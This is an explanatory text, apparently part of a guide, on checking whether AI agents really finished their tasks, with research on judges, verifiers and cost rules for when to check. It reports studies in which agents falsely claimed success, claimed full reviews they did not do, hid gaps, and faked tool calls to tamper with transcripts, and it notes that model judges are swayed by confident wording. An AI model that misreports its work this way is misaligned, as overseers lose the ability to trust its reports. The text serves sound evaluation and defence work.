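In these studies, each model did the work from scratch. A model that reviews the first agent's solution may be less independent, especially if it also reads the agent's explanation. It is therefore safer to give the second model only the request and ask it for the expected results. If the second model's expected result for a €50 order is free shipping and the first agent's code charges €4.90, at least one of them is wrong, and the agent can reread the request to find out which.

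Agreement is weaker evidence, particularly when the request is unclear. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. The shop's request, for example, doesn't mention vouchers. Two models may both assume that a €55 order with a €10 voucher still ships free, but only the owner can confirm whether it should.

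## Judging from outside whether the task was done

When the coding agent finishes the shipping change, the shop's owner gets a message: "Shipping is now free on orders of €50 or more, and all tests pass." He didn't watch the agent work, and he may not be able to read its code. In a larger shop, the message might go to a program that puts the change live as soon as an agent reports success. Either way, someone has to decide how much to trust the message.

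### What the report, the trajectory and the environment can establish

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | What the agent claims | Whether any of it is true |
| The trajectory | Which actions the agent took, in what order, and what came back | Whether a misleading reply hid a failure, and what has changed since |
| The final environment | What is true now, wherever the judge can look | Who made the change, what was there before, and what happened out of the judge's reach |

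The two claims in the owner's message need different evidence. He can check whether shipping is free at €50 by placing a €50 order in a test copy of the shop. But he needs the trajectory to check whether the agent ran the tests, because a test run usually leaves no trace in the shop.

The trajectory is good evidence only if the harness records it where the agent can't change it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) cites an investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, carried out by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Agents that expected a scorer to read their transcripts tried out ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

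### False success

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, defines false success as an agent's claim to have completed a task when the state of the environment shows otherwise. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has refunded $686 to her card, but the database has no record of the refund. The customer believes the matter is closed, and nobody checks until the money fails to arrive.

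Advani first analysed 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench by eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark compares each run's final state with a reference, and 1,730 runs failed. To sort the failures, Advani searched each agent's last message for typical phrases, such as "has been processed" for a claim of success and "I'm unable to" for an admission of failure. This gave 616 false successes (36% of failures), 753 honest failures (44%) and 361 unclear cases. These phrases show that the agent made a claim, but not whether the claim was false. An agent that truthfully reported one refund in a task that also required an exchange could be counted as a false success. A manual review of 200 labelled runs agreed with 91.5% of the labels, so this probably didn't happen often.

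False successes made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the state independently. Independent checking may have reduced false claims, but telecom is the only domain that allows it and had only 15 cases. The share also varied widely between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen tended to reason about why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

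The second part of the study used AppWorld, where an agent ends its run by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so its claim doesn't have to be inferred from the wording of a message. Advani left out two of the four agent designs because they wrote "success" whenever they finished. The other two produced 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status, and in 1,425 of them (75.8%) the agent had written "success". The models used (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder) were much older than those in the first part, so this figure is weak evidence about current agents.

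Both figures are shares of failed runs, but someone who receives a report of success needs to know what share of such reports are true. As with a passed check, that depends heavily on how often the agent gets this kind of task right.

In AppWorld, agents of the two designs reported success 2,014 times, and 589 of these reports (29%) were true. In tau2-bench, the agents succeeded far more often. About 93% of their success claims were true, assuming that every successful run ended with such a claim and leaving out the unclear cases. An owner can find out how far to trust his own agent's reports only by counting how many turn out to be true.

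### Why confident wording misleads a model judge

A common way to check such reports is to give the trajectory to another model and ask whether the agent completed the task. Advani tested five judges on 295 tau2-bench runs with several prompts and measured their AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random true success. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

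No judge scored above 0.64. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached that score when Advani removed the agent's closing message, and scored 0.58 when it could read the message. It scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, including the expected actions, so the judges weren't short of information about the task.

The judges seem to have relied on the agent's tone. They compared two failed runs, one in which the agent confidently claimed success and one in which it admitted a problem. Between 70% and 82% of the time, they rated the run with the admission as more likely to have failed.

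A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. Advani suggests using it to choose runs for a person to review. Flagging a tenth of all runs caught 72% of the false successes, and half of the flagged runs were false alarms. Advani also says the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of human review. That comparison is unfair because the published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test set and almost half of the judge's. Even a perfect judge could find only about a fifth of the false successes in its set by flagging a tenth of the runs. The classifier still has the higher AUROC, which doesn't depend on the share of false successes, but its score fell below 0.7 when it moved between airline and retail tasks.

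The AppWorld results are weaker evidence against judges. The best judge scored 0.54, but all 200 runs in that test had failed, so a judge that correctly labeled every run a failure would also have scored about 0.5.

### Work that the agent reports but didn't do

An agent can also misreport its own actions. Smyth and colleagues use the term "overclaiming" for a final response that describes work the agent's transcript shows it didn't do. Overclaiming is separate from false success, since an agent that skipped half the files it claims to have read may still give the right answer, and one that read every file and ran every test may mistakenly report success.

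Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, contains five review tasks, such as auditing a billing service's code for security problems or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files in a task fit into each model's context, and the prompt asks the agent to report how it scoped its review. The researchers counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it appeared in the output of any tool call, including calls by subagents. They ran twelve models, most 20 times per task.

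Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. They explicitly claimed full coverage in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. The table gives the number of runs for some of the models.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed full coverage | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
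|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 44 | 31 | 3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 8 | 54 | 20 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 31 | 8 | 21 |
| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 409 | 213 | 152 |

Even if all 366 complete reviews had claimed full coverage, fewer than half of the claims (366 of 775) would have been true.

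The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents reported 83.2% of them when they had read all the relevant lines but only 1.8% when they hadn't. In runs where the agent falsely claimed a full review, it missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% in runs where it had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8%), but their readers at least knew that the review was incomplete.

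Telling agents to hand parts of the review to subagents led them to cover more files, but it didn't make them more honest when a review was still incomplete. In 83% to 100% of those incomplete reviews, depending on the model, the agents still hid or denied the gap.

These rates shouldn't be applied to agent work in general. Smyth and colleagues deliberately built long, scattered reviews because shorter ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. A model, Claude Opus 4.8, also decided what each report claimed, but it had an easier job than Advani's judges because the researchers had already worked out from the tool calls which files the agent had opened. The judge only had to compare the report with that list.

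Developers now track this behaviour in system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what risks they found. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims". Anthropic also acknowledges in the card for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator thezvi summarises an earlier Anthropic card as showing clearly better honesty, especially when the model works as an agent. One form of this behaviour is claiming to have run a check that never ran, which the recipient can detect by looking for the check in the trajectory.

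### Judges that probe the final environment

A judge that reads only the trajectory can't see whether a file was saved if no screenshot or command shows it. Several newer judges therefore operate the computer themselves after the agent has stopped.

VAGEN, which Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built, begins with the cheapest evidence:

1. It reads the task, the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. Another model writes this summary and leaves out the agent's plans, which may contain mistakes.
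2. If that doesn't settle the matter, it looks at earlier screenshots.
3. If it still can't decide, it runs commands or clicks through the programs to inspect the current state.

On OSWorld tasks attempted by Claude Sonnet 4.5, VAGEN agreed with human labels in 92.9% of cases and with the benchmark's test scripts in 83.1%. The researchers attribute the difference to scripts that reject valid solutions. VAGEN used an average of 17.4 steps, 11.9 screenshots and 1,218 output tokens per judgement. Without the tools for inspecting the environment, it used less than half as many screenshots (5.4) and output tokens (532), but its agreement with the scripts fell by 4.6 percentage points to 78.5%.

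Two unrelated papers from October 2026 both call their system VeriCUA. The one by Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, trains a small model to decide what to check and when to stop. This judge sends its open questions to a second model, the probe, which inspects the screen and reports back, at most twice per run. The training rewards depend on whether the verdict was right and whether the judge used the probe:

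| Verdict | Without probing | After probing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Suppose the judge would be right with probability p from the screenshots alone and with probability q after probing. Leaving unresolved verdicts aside, its expected reward is 1.7p − 0.7 without probing and q − 0.3 with it, so probing pays when

q > 1.7p − 0.4.

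A judge that is right 70% of the time from screenshots should probe only if this would raise its accuracy above 79%. Probing is never worthwhile for a judge whose accuracy from screenshots exceeds about 82%.

Training also improved the judge's requests to the probe. One task required notes on every slide of a presentation. When GPT-5.4 served as the judge, it had the probe compare the slides one by one and never reached a verdict. The trained judge had the probe look for a slide without notes, and finding one was enough to prove that the agent had failed.

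The table gives the share of verdicts that matched each benchmark's own evaluator.

| Judge | OSWorld (desktop) | MobileWorld (phone) | WebArena-Verified (web) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained judge, 4 billion parameters | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| The same model without this training | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with examples | 81.4% | 66.3% | 58.5% | 68.7% |

On OSWorld, the only benchmark used in training, the trained judge was hardly more accurate than GPT-5.4. Its main advantage was that its probe used fewer tokens, with reductions of 47.6% to 59.8% across the three benchmarks. Wang and colleagues didn't count the judge's own tokens, because token counts and prices differ between models, so the total saving is unknown. All three judges did poorly on web tasks.

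The other VeriCUA, by Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, needs no special training. It explores the environment before it decides what to check. On a phone, for example, it first finds out which apps are installed and how their databases are organised. It then turns the task into separate requirements and writes short checks for each one, using a fixed list of operations that only read. (Wang and colleagues merely instruct their probe not to change anything.)

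VeriCUA marks each requirement of a task as met, unmet or unknown. It may use the agent's completion message to decide where to look, but never as proof. One reading of stored data is enough to mark a requirement met, while marking it unmet takes two separate checks. If a necessary requirement stays unknown and none is unmet, VeriCUA gives no verdict. In one case, the agent had recorded three clips when the task asked for one video. Two simpler judges accepted the run, but VeriCUA rejected it after reading the phone's media store.

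| Benchmark | Accuracy, with no verdict counted as failure | Runs with a verdict | Accuracy on those runs | Failed runs accepted | Failed runs accepted by a judge that saw only the last screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 90.5% | 82% | 95.1% | 7.7% | 15.4% |
| OSWorld | 79.5% | 78% | 88.7% | 13.9% | 27.9% |
| ScienceBoard | 86.4% | 70% | 91.6% | 5.4% | 24.8% |

The ScienceBoard figure looks better than it is, because agents failed 76% of those tasks and a judge that rejected everything would have been right 76% of the time. Sun and colleagues found that about 18 of the 28 failures their system had supposedly accepted on OSWorld were successes that the benchmark had wrongly marked as failures, so the OSWorld figure looks worse than it is.

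In the AndroidWorld test, the system used 39,200 tokens and took 97 seconds per run. A model that wrote a single checking script without exploring first used 16,200 tokens and took 60 seconds.

Looking for more evidence helps most when the judge can still open the environment. This VeriCUA loses much of its advantage when it has only a recording. On one collection of recorded runs, it used more than 345,000 tokens per run and reached 87.2% accuracy, while a single call to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 89.7%.

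The accuracy figures of the two systems can't be compared directly, even on OSWorld, because the systems judged different agents' runs. Also, Wang and colleagues always count a missing verdict as an error, while Sun and colleagues count it as correct if the run had failed.

### A final report that the reader can check

The recipient's work is easier if the report lists each claim with the evidence for it. The owner's message about shipping could look like this:

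| Claim | Check behind it | When | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A €50.00 order ships free | Order in the test shop; the receipt shows €0.00 for shipping | 14:12, after the last edit | Whether the live shop does the same, since the change isn't live yet |
| A €49.99 order still costs €4.90 to ship | Order in the test shop; the receipt shows €4.90 | 14:13, after the last edit | The same |
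| All existing tests pass | `pytest`: 212 passed, none failed | 14:05, before the last edit at 14:10 | Whether they pass on the final code |
| The page of shipping prices is correct | None | Never | Whether the prices on it are right |
| Vouchers work as the owner wants | None; the request doesn't mention them | Never | Whether a €55 order with a €10 voucher should ship free |

The original message contained two confident claims. The table shows that the tests ran before the last edit, that nobody has checked the price page, and that the owner still has a decision to make.

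The model shouldn't fill in the whole form by itself. The agents in OverclaimBench also had to describe the scope of their reviews, and most of those whose reviews had gaps hid them. The harness can copy the second and third columns from its own record of the tool calls and leave the model to write the claims and the open questions. It can also reject any claim that cites a check that never ran, as Sun and colleagues' harness does with its verifier's findings. For a review of many files, it can list the files the agent never opened.

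The claims should be as exact as the request. "The customer has been charged" is true even if the customer was charged twice, and in Li's experiments agents reported most runs with duplicates as complete. Verifying that "there is exactly one charge of €60 for this order" requires a list of the charges, which would reveal a second one.

A program that receives the form can apply Sun and colleagues' rule. The task is done if every necessary claim is true, it has failed if any is false, and otherwise the result is unknown. In the example the result is unknown, so the program should rerun the tests and ask the owner about vouchers before making the change live. A complete form can still be wrong, because agents' own checks miss many errors. The owner can protect himself by repeating the check that matters most to him, in this case by placing one €50 order.

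## How often to check, given tokens, time and context

The shop's owner can place one test order in a minute. An agent that checked every action as carefully would be slow and expensive, and most of its checks would find nothing wrong, so somebody has to decide which actions to check and when.

### What a check costs

An agent uses tokens to request a check and to read the reply. The harness resends the conversation on every later call, so the model processes the reply again each time. If the check needs its own model call, that call also processes the conversation so far.

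This repeated text makes up nearly all the text a coding agent processes. In *FlowPlan*, Sepidband, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with two models on three benchmarks. Between 96% and 98% of the tokens were cache reads, meaning text that the provider had stored from an earlier call. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, the agent used an average of 3.7 million tokens per bug, enough to be expensive even at the lower price for cached text.

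Checking accounts for much of an agent's token use. On SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified, Haiku used about two-thirds of its tokens after its first edit, in roughly 31 more calls that reread files, inspected diffs and ran tests. Some of those calls also corrected the fix, so checking used at most about two-thirds of the tokens. Late calls use many tokens because the conversation is long by then.

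Checks also take time. Besides the fixed waits after clicks and the wait for a late commit, a large project's test suite can run for many minutes.

Frequent checks also clutter the model's context. Old results stay there, and the model may mistake an outdated reading for the current state or overlook something important among dozens of routine results.

### Removing old observations

The simplest way to reduce clutter is masking, in which the harness leaves older observations out of the conversation. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) tested this on software engineering agents in *The Complexity Trap*. Masking cost half as much as keeping everything. Agents using it solved as many problems as those using a more complicated method, in which a model summarises the history, and sometimes solved slightly more. A hybrid of the two methods cost 7% less than masking alone.

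However, removing text can take extra tokens and computation. Sepidband and colleagues also tested AgentDiet, which has a second model periodically compress the history. It used between 79% and 113% of the normal number of tokens, depending on the model and benchmark. The second model uses tokens itself, and a provider can't reuse its stored copy of a conversation that has changed.

There is little evidence that removing old observations makes agents more accurate. With AgentDiet, the share of bugs fixed fell slightly in four of the six combinations of model and benchmark, stayed the same in one and rose in one. All of these differences could be due to chance. The main reasons to remove old checks are therefore to reduce cost and the risk that the model relies on an outdated reading.

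The harness should remove a check's output as soon as the model has used it, because little text follows it and the provider can still reuse almost everything before it. Better still, the harness can run the check itself and give the model only a short verdict, such as "address matches, version 8, 14:12", adding the details if the verdict is false or unknown. Either way, the harness should keep its own record of the full output, which the final report may need as evidence.

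### A rule for deciding

A check is worth its cost if it saves more on average than it uses. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, d the chance that the check detects the error, S the saving from finding the error now instead of later, and C the cost of the check. The agent should check when

p × d × S > C.

Suppose an edit has a 5% chance of being wrong and a read-back detects 60% of such errors. If the agent misses the error, it wastes ten more calls before it notices. Each call processes 30,000 tokens from the cache, at an assumed one-tenth of the normal price, and 500 new ones. That is equivalent to 3,500 tokens at full price, or 35,000 for all ten calls. The expected saving is

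0.05 × 0.60 × 35,000 = 1,050 tokens.

The cost depends on how the agent runs the check and how long the result stays in the conversation. If the check adds r tokens, n later calls process them again, and cached text costs a fraction α of the normal price, then

C = r(1 + αn).

A check that needs a separate model call costs an extra αL, where L is the length of the conversation so far. The table shows the result for a 300-token read-back.

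| How the agent runs the read-back | Cost | Worth it for a saving of 1,050? |
|---|---|---|
| The harness adds it to the edit's reply and drops it after use | 300 | Yes |
| The harness adds it to the edit's reply, and 20 later calls carry it | 900 | Yes, but only just |
| The harness adds it to the edit's reply, and 40 later calls carry it | 1,500 | No |
| The agent makes a separate call, and the harness drops the result after use | 3,300 | No |

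The same read-back can therefore be worthwhile or wasteful. In this example, keeping it in context stops being worthwhile after 25 later calls. A separate call adds far more overhead than the text it returns, so it makes sense to combine the check with the action, such as by running the edit and `git diff` in one command.

S is easy to overestimate. If the next action would reveal an error anyway, finding it now saves almost nothing. Finding an error also saves less if the agent can't repair it, and the terminal agents that Luo and colleagues studied repaired only about half of the errors they found by checking.

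### False alarms and irreversible harm

A check can also report an error that isn't there, and the agent then spends tokens looking for it or damages work that was correct. Let f be the chance of a false alarm when the action was right, and A the average cost of responding to one. Some errors also cause harm that more tokens can't repair. If H is the harm that the agent can still prevent by finding the error now, the rule becomes

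p × d × (S + H) − (1 − p) × f × A > C.

In Luo's study, nearly one in ten correct solutions failed the agent's own check. If f is 10% and each false alarm uses 3,000 tokens, false alarms in the example use an average of 0.95 × 0.10 × 3,000 = 285 tokens per check. The expected saving falls from 1,050 to 765 tokens, which is still more than the 300 tokens the read-back uses. If each false alarm used more than about 7,900 tokens, the check would use more tokens than it saved.

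A check usually prevents more loss, on average, than its tokens cost. Suppose the shop is about to send a €60 parcel, and there is a 0.1% chance that the new address is wrong. A read-back that detects 60% of such errors prevents an average loss of 0.001 × 0.60 × €60, or 3.6 cents. At an assumed price of €2 per million tokens, even the 1,500-token version costs 0.3 cents, a twelfth of that.

But H includes only harm that the agent can still prevent. Once the parcel has left, the same read-back may help the shop apologise sooner, but it can't stop the delivery. An agent should therefore check its earlier work immediately before an irreversible action, even if it has found no sign of trouble.

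Nobody knows p, d or f exactly for a new task, but an operator can estimate them from past runs by counting how often each kind of action failed and how often a check detected the failure. Rough estimates are often enough, since the two sides of the rule can differ by a factor of ten or more.

### Tests that agents write for themselves

Writing a new test is one of the checks that takes a coding agent the most tokens and time, because the agent has to write the file, run it, read the output and often correct the test itself. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified to see how test-writing relates to the number of issues solved.

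They first took 3,000 published runs, in which six models each attempted the same 500 issues. All six used mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness that lets the model do everything through shell commands. Its prompt suggests testing edge cases but leaves the choice of tests to the model. The researchers counted a Python file as a test file if its name followed the usual pattern, such as `test_fee.py`.

They also counted the assertions and print statements in these files. An assertion, such as `assert fee == 0`, fails automatically if the value is wrong, while a print statement, such as `print(fee)`, only displays the value. The last two columns give the averages for solved issues where the agent wrote a test file.

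| Model | Runs with a new test file | Issues solved | Assertions | Prints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% | 5.1 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% | Too few files | Too few files |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% | 2.9 | 19.0 |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% | 7.4 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% | 3.6 | 15.9 |

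GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file, yet it solved nearly as many issues as the best model. It may still have tested its work, because the count leaves out existing tests and short checks typed into the shell.

Across five of the models, prints outnumbered assertions by about five to one. Agents seem to use many of these files to find out what the code does, which can help them understand a bug but is a weak check on the finished fix. More than half of the assertions in each model's files required one exact value, so they depended on the agent expecting the right value.

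Agents averaged 6.5 runs of their new tests on issues they failed to solve, compared with 4.8 on issues they solved. Hard issues probably lead to both more testing and more failures, so this difference doesn't show that testing causes failure.

The researchers then changed the prompt for four models and ran all 500 issues again. They asked two models to write at least one new test file and told the other two not to write any.

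| Model | New instruction | Issues solved | 95% interval for the change, in percentage points | Input tokens per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 359 → 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 371 → 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 | −3.7%, possibly by chance |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no test files | 317 → 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no test files | 300 → 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 | −32.9% |

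Without new test files, Kimi used about half as many input tokens and solved 13 fewer issues. None of the four changes in issues solved was statistically significant, but that doesn't prove the tests were useless. Kimi's interval runs from a loss of 32 issues to a gain of 6. To show that the tests made no practical difference, the researchers would have had to choose the smallest loss that matters, perhaps two percentage points, and find an interval that excluded losses that large. Kimi's and DeepSeek's intervals both include larger losses. Chen and colleagues say their results don't establish equal effectiveness.

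The experiment also didn't compare testing with no testing, because the agents could still run the project's existing tests and short checks in the shell. Kimi wrote test files in about 30% of its runs despite being told not to.

The results are also harder to interpret because each model attempted each issue only once per prompt, and some of the original runs used another version of the harness or another connection to the model. With the new prompt, GPT-5.2 solved 27 issues it had failed before and failed 27 it had solved. Some of these outcomes would probably have changed even with the same prompt.

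Over 500 issues, Kimi saved about 164 million input tokens. If the lack of new tests caused all 13 lost solutions, each of those solutions had taken about 12.6 million tokens, 12 times Kimi's average for a solved issue. But at an assumed average price of $0.20 per million tokens, mostly for cached text, that is about $2.50 per extra solution, far less than the cost of an hour of a programmer's time.

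### Forbidding agents to run code

*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, 2026) tested what happens when agents can't run code. It compared three coding agents under four sets of rules about running code, in 3,000 attempts to fix 200 SWE-bench bugs. Agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task. For the commercial agents with leading models, the share of bugs fixed differed by only 1.25 percentage points between attempts with unrestricted code execution and attempts with none. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

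Sepidband and colleagues repeated this condition with Claude Code. The table gives the share of problems solved and the tokens used without running code as a percentage of normal use. SecBench consists of security flaws in C and C++ programs.

| Benchmark | Model | Solved normally | Solved without running code | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 48.1% | 81% |
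| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.5% | 50.6% | 79% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.0% | 57.3% | 71% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.9% | 75.2% | 56% |
| SecBench | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.0% | 31.4% | 68% |
| SecBench | Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.9% | 39.1% | 81% |

The success rate rose in four rows and fell in two, but none of these changes was significant. Each row comes from one run on each of 158 to 218 problems, so the comparison could easily miss a real difference of a few points. The token savings were significant in every row.

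These results suggest that agents run too many tests on routine bug fixes, but they don't justify removing tests entirely. Lin found that running code helped mainly with some of the bugs, so an agent that never runs code will do worse on those. A benchmark also runs its own tests on the finished work, whereas in the shop the agent's tests may be the only ones run before the change goes live.

### Four policies

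| Policy | Main advantage | Main weakness | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every action | Finds an error before other work depends on it | Pays for many checks that find nothing | Checks that the harness can run almost for free |
| Check at milestones | Covers a finished piece of work at once | The agent or harness has to recognise the milestone | Long tasks with natural stages |
| Check when the risk is high | Spends most where an error is likely or harmful | Misses errors that give no warning | Unfamiliar, uncertain or irreversible actions |
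| Check only at the end | Costs least and tests the whole result | Early errors spread, and some harm is already done | Short tasks that are easy to undo |

A regular interval is the simplest compromise between checking every action and checking only at the end. Suppose the agent checks after every k steps, each step has a chance p of introducing an error, and every step taken after an error is wasted at a cost of w. An error then wastes about k/2 steps on average before the next check finds it. The cost per step is roughly

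C/k + pwk/2,

which is lowest when

k = √(2C / pw).

With C at 1,500 tokens, w at 3,000 and an error rate of 1%, the best interval is ten steps. If the error rate rises to 4%, the best interval falls to five steps. The formula assumes that errors are equally likely at every step and that a check always finds them. Real errors cluster around particular actions, so checking after those actions can work better than checking at fixed intervals.

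### Choosing the moment on a screen

*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares checking at regular intervals with checking when triggered by events. In the system it describes, a small, cheap model operates the screen by default, and two even smaller programs read the model's recent reasoning and actions after every step.

The stuck monitor looks for signs that the agent is repeating itself or making no progress. If it finds them, a large model takes the next step. The milestone monitor looks for the end of a meaningful part of the task. When it finds one, a large model compares the current screenshot with the one from the last verified milestone to judge whether the steps in between made progress and whether the screen shows what the user wanted. If not, the large model takes over.

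The researchers compared this with a system that ran the same large-model check every three, five or seven steps, and reported the result for the best interval.

| Benchmark | Policy | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop) | Regular checks | 55.1% | $0.07 |
| OSWorld (desktop) | Stuck and milestone monitors | 58.2% | $0.05 |
| WebArena (web) | Regular checks | 52.5% | $0.24 |
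| WebArena (web) | Stuck and milestone monitors | 58.8% | $0.21 |

The monitors did better and cost less on both benchmarks. The gap was larger on WebArena, where tasks take only about ten steps, so a check at regular intervals can easily come too early or miss the end of the task. Part of the advantage may come from the stuck monitor, which can call for help at any time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of when the milestone checks happen.

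On OSWorld, the system also performed almost as well as using the large model for everything. The large model, Kimi K2.5, completed 60.1% of tasks on its own at $0.132 each, while the small model alone completed 43.3% at $0.022.

The stuck monitor was much more accurate than the milestone monitor. Its alarms were right 91% of the time, and it found 92% of the stuck steps. The milestone monitor was right 59% of the time when it reported a milestone, and it found 65% of the milestones. Another model labelled the steps, so these figures measure agreement with that model. A false milestone is tolerable because it adds only one unnecessary check. A missed milestone is worse because an error may go unnoticed until the next milestone.

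Neither monitor has access to the screen, so if a click fails silently and the agent confidently moves on, its text may contain no sign of trouble. Monitors like these need a few checks that don't depend on how the agent describes its progress, such as a read-back before a payment.

### Grouping actions that need no check between them

An agent can also save calls by performing several actions before it looks. In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on simulated desktop and web tasks with a fixed limit on the number of steps. Their smaller model began with about one action per step and ended with 1.4 to 1.9. Its runs became 33% to 45% shorter, while its completion rate stayed about the same.

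The agent grouped sequences of actions with predictable results, such as clicking "File", "Export" and "PDF", filling in a form, or copying and pasting. It didn't group actions whose results depended on a network reply or on a dialog it had to read first. Wang and colleagues saw this pattern when they inspected the runs, but they give no counts, and they ran their largest training experiments only once.

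This is close to what the cost rule recommends. A menu click rarely goes wrong, and one screenshot at the end of a short group of clicks usually reveals a failure. A network reply is less predictable, and the next action often depends on it. The agent should still stop and check before pressing a button such as "Pay" or "Send", even if everything up to that point is predictable.

### What checking every step costs a coding agent

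*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) measured how much computing extra scrutiny takes at different points in a coding run. The system scores proposed actions before the agent takes them and doesn't look at the environment again to confirm their effects, so the study is evidence about where to use extra computing, not about how well read-backs work.

In a preliminary experiment, the model MiniMax-M2.7 worked on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. At each selected step, it proposed five possible actions, scored them and carried out the best one.

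| Steps with extra scrutiny | Share of steps | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00× |
| Every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32× |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39× |
| While editing the fix | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35× |
| While testing the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97× |
| While finishing the task | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29× |

Scrutinizing every step more than doubled the cost and raised the score by only half a percentage point. Scrutinizing the last 4% cost much less and had the highest score. But the researchers ran each setting only once, except the one in the first row, where three runs had a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The ranking by issues solved could therefore be due to chance, though the differences in cost are clear. The costs in the last three rows exclude the cost of running the model that identified the stage of the work.

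Scrutinising every step made runs shorter, because better actions avoid detours. But according to Zou and colleagues, it would have needed to shorten them by 66% to offset its own overhead, and the largest reduction in their main experiments was 19%. If the system scrutinised only 5% of steps, a 9% reduction would be enough.

They then trained a small model to decide which actions needed a closer look. With the small model's help, MiniMax-M2.7 solved 77.2% of issues, up from 75.5%, at 1.09 times the normal cost. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 72.6% to 74.3% at 1.13 times the cost. In both cases, fewer than 4% of steps received a closer look. The researchers counted the small model as free because they ran it on their own machines, so an operator who had to pay for it would have higher costs.

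### Knowing when to stop

An agent can also check the same finished work too many times. Sepidband and colleagues designed FlowPlan to give a coding agent a clear stopping point. Before editing a function, the agent states how the function's structure should change, for instance by adding a condition at line 272. After the edit, a tool compares the change with the plan. If they match, the agent can finish.

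On SWE-bench Verified, Haiku used 32% to 35% as many tokens with FlowPlan as without it, and about three-quarters of the saving came after the first edit. The share of issues solved fell from 61.0% to 58.7% in one version and 56.4% in the other, while on SWE-bench Pro it rose by three to four points. None of these changes in the share solved was significant.

Stopping at this point uses few resources partly because the tool checks only whether the agent made the change it planned, not whether the plan was right. Across the three benchmarks, 91% of edits matched the agent's plan, but 38% of the plans differed from the developers' own fix. Some of those plans were valid alternatives, but many were mistakes. It would be safer to also run one test based on the original request before stopping.

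### A schedule for changing 200 prices

Suppose the shop's agent has to raise the prices of 200 products by 10%, in ten batches of 20, and then email the new price list to customers. It saves the old prices first. A reasonable schedule combines all four policies.

| Moment | Check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| After every batch | The harness adds the number of changed products to the reply | It costs a few tokens and needs no extra call |
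| After the first batch | The agent reads back all 20 products and compares them with the old prices | A mistake in the calculation would affect the other 180 products too |
| After an error, a timeout or a count other than 20 | The agent reads back that batch before doing anything else | An error is now much more likely, and running the batch again could raise some prices twice |
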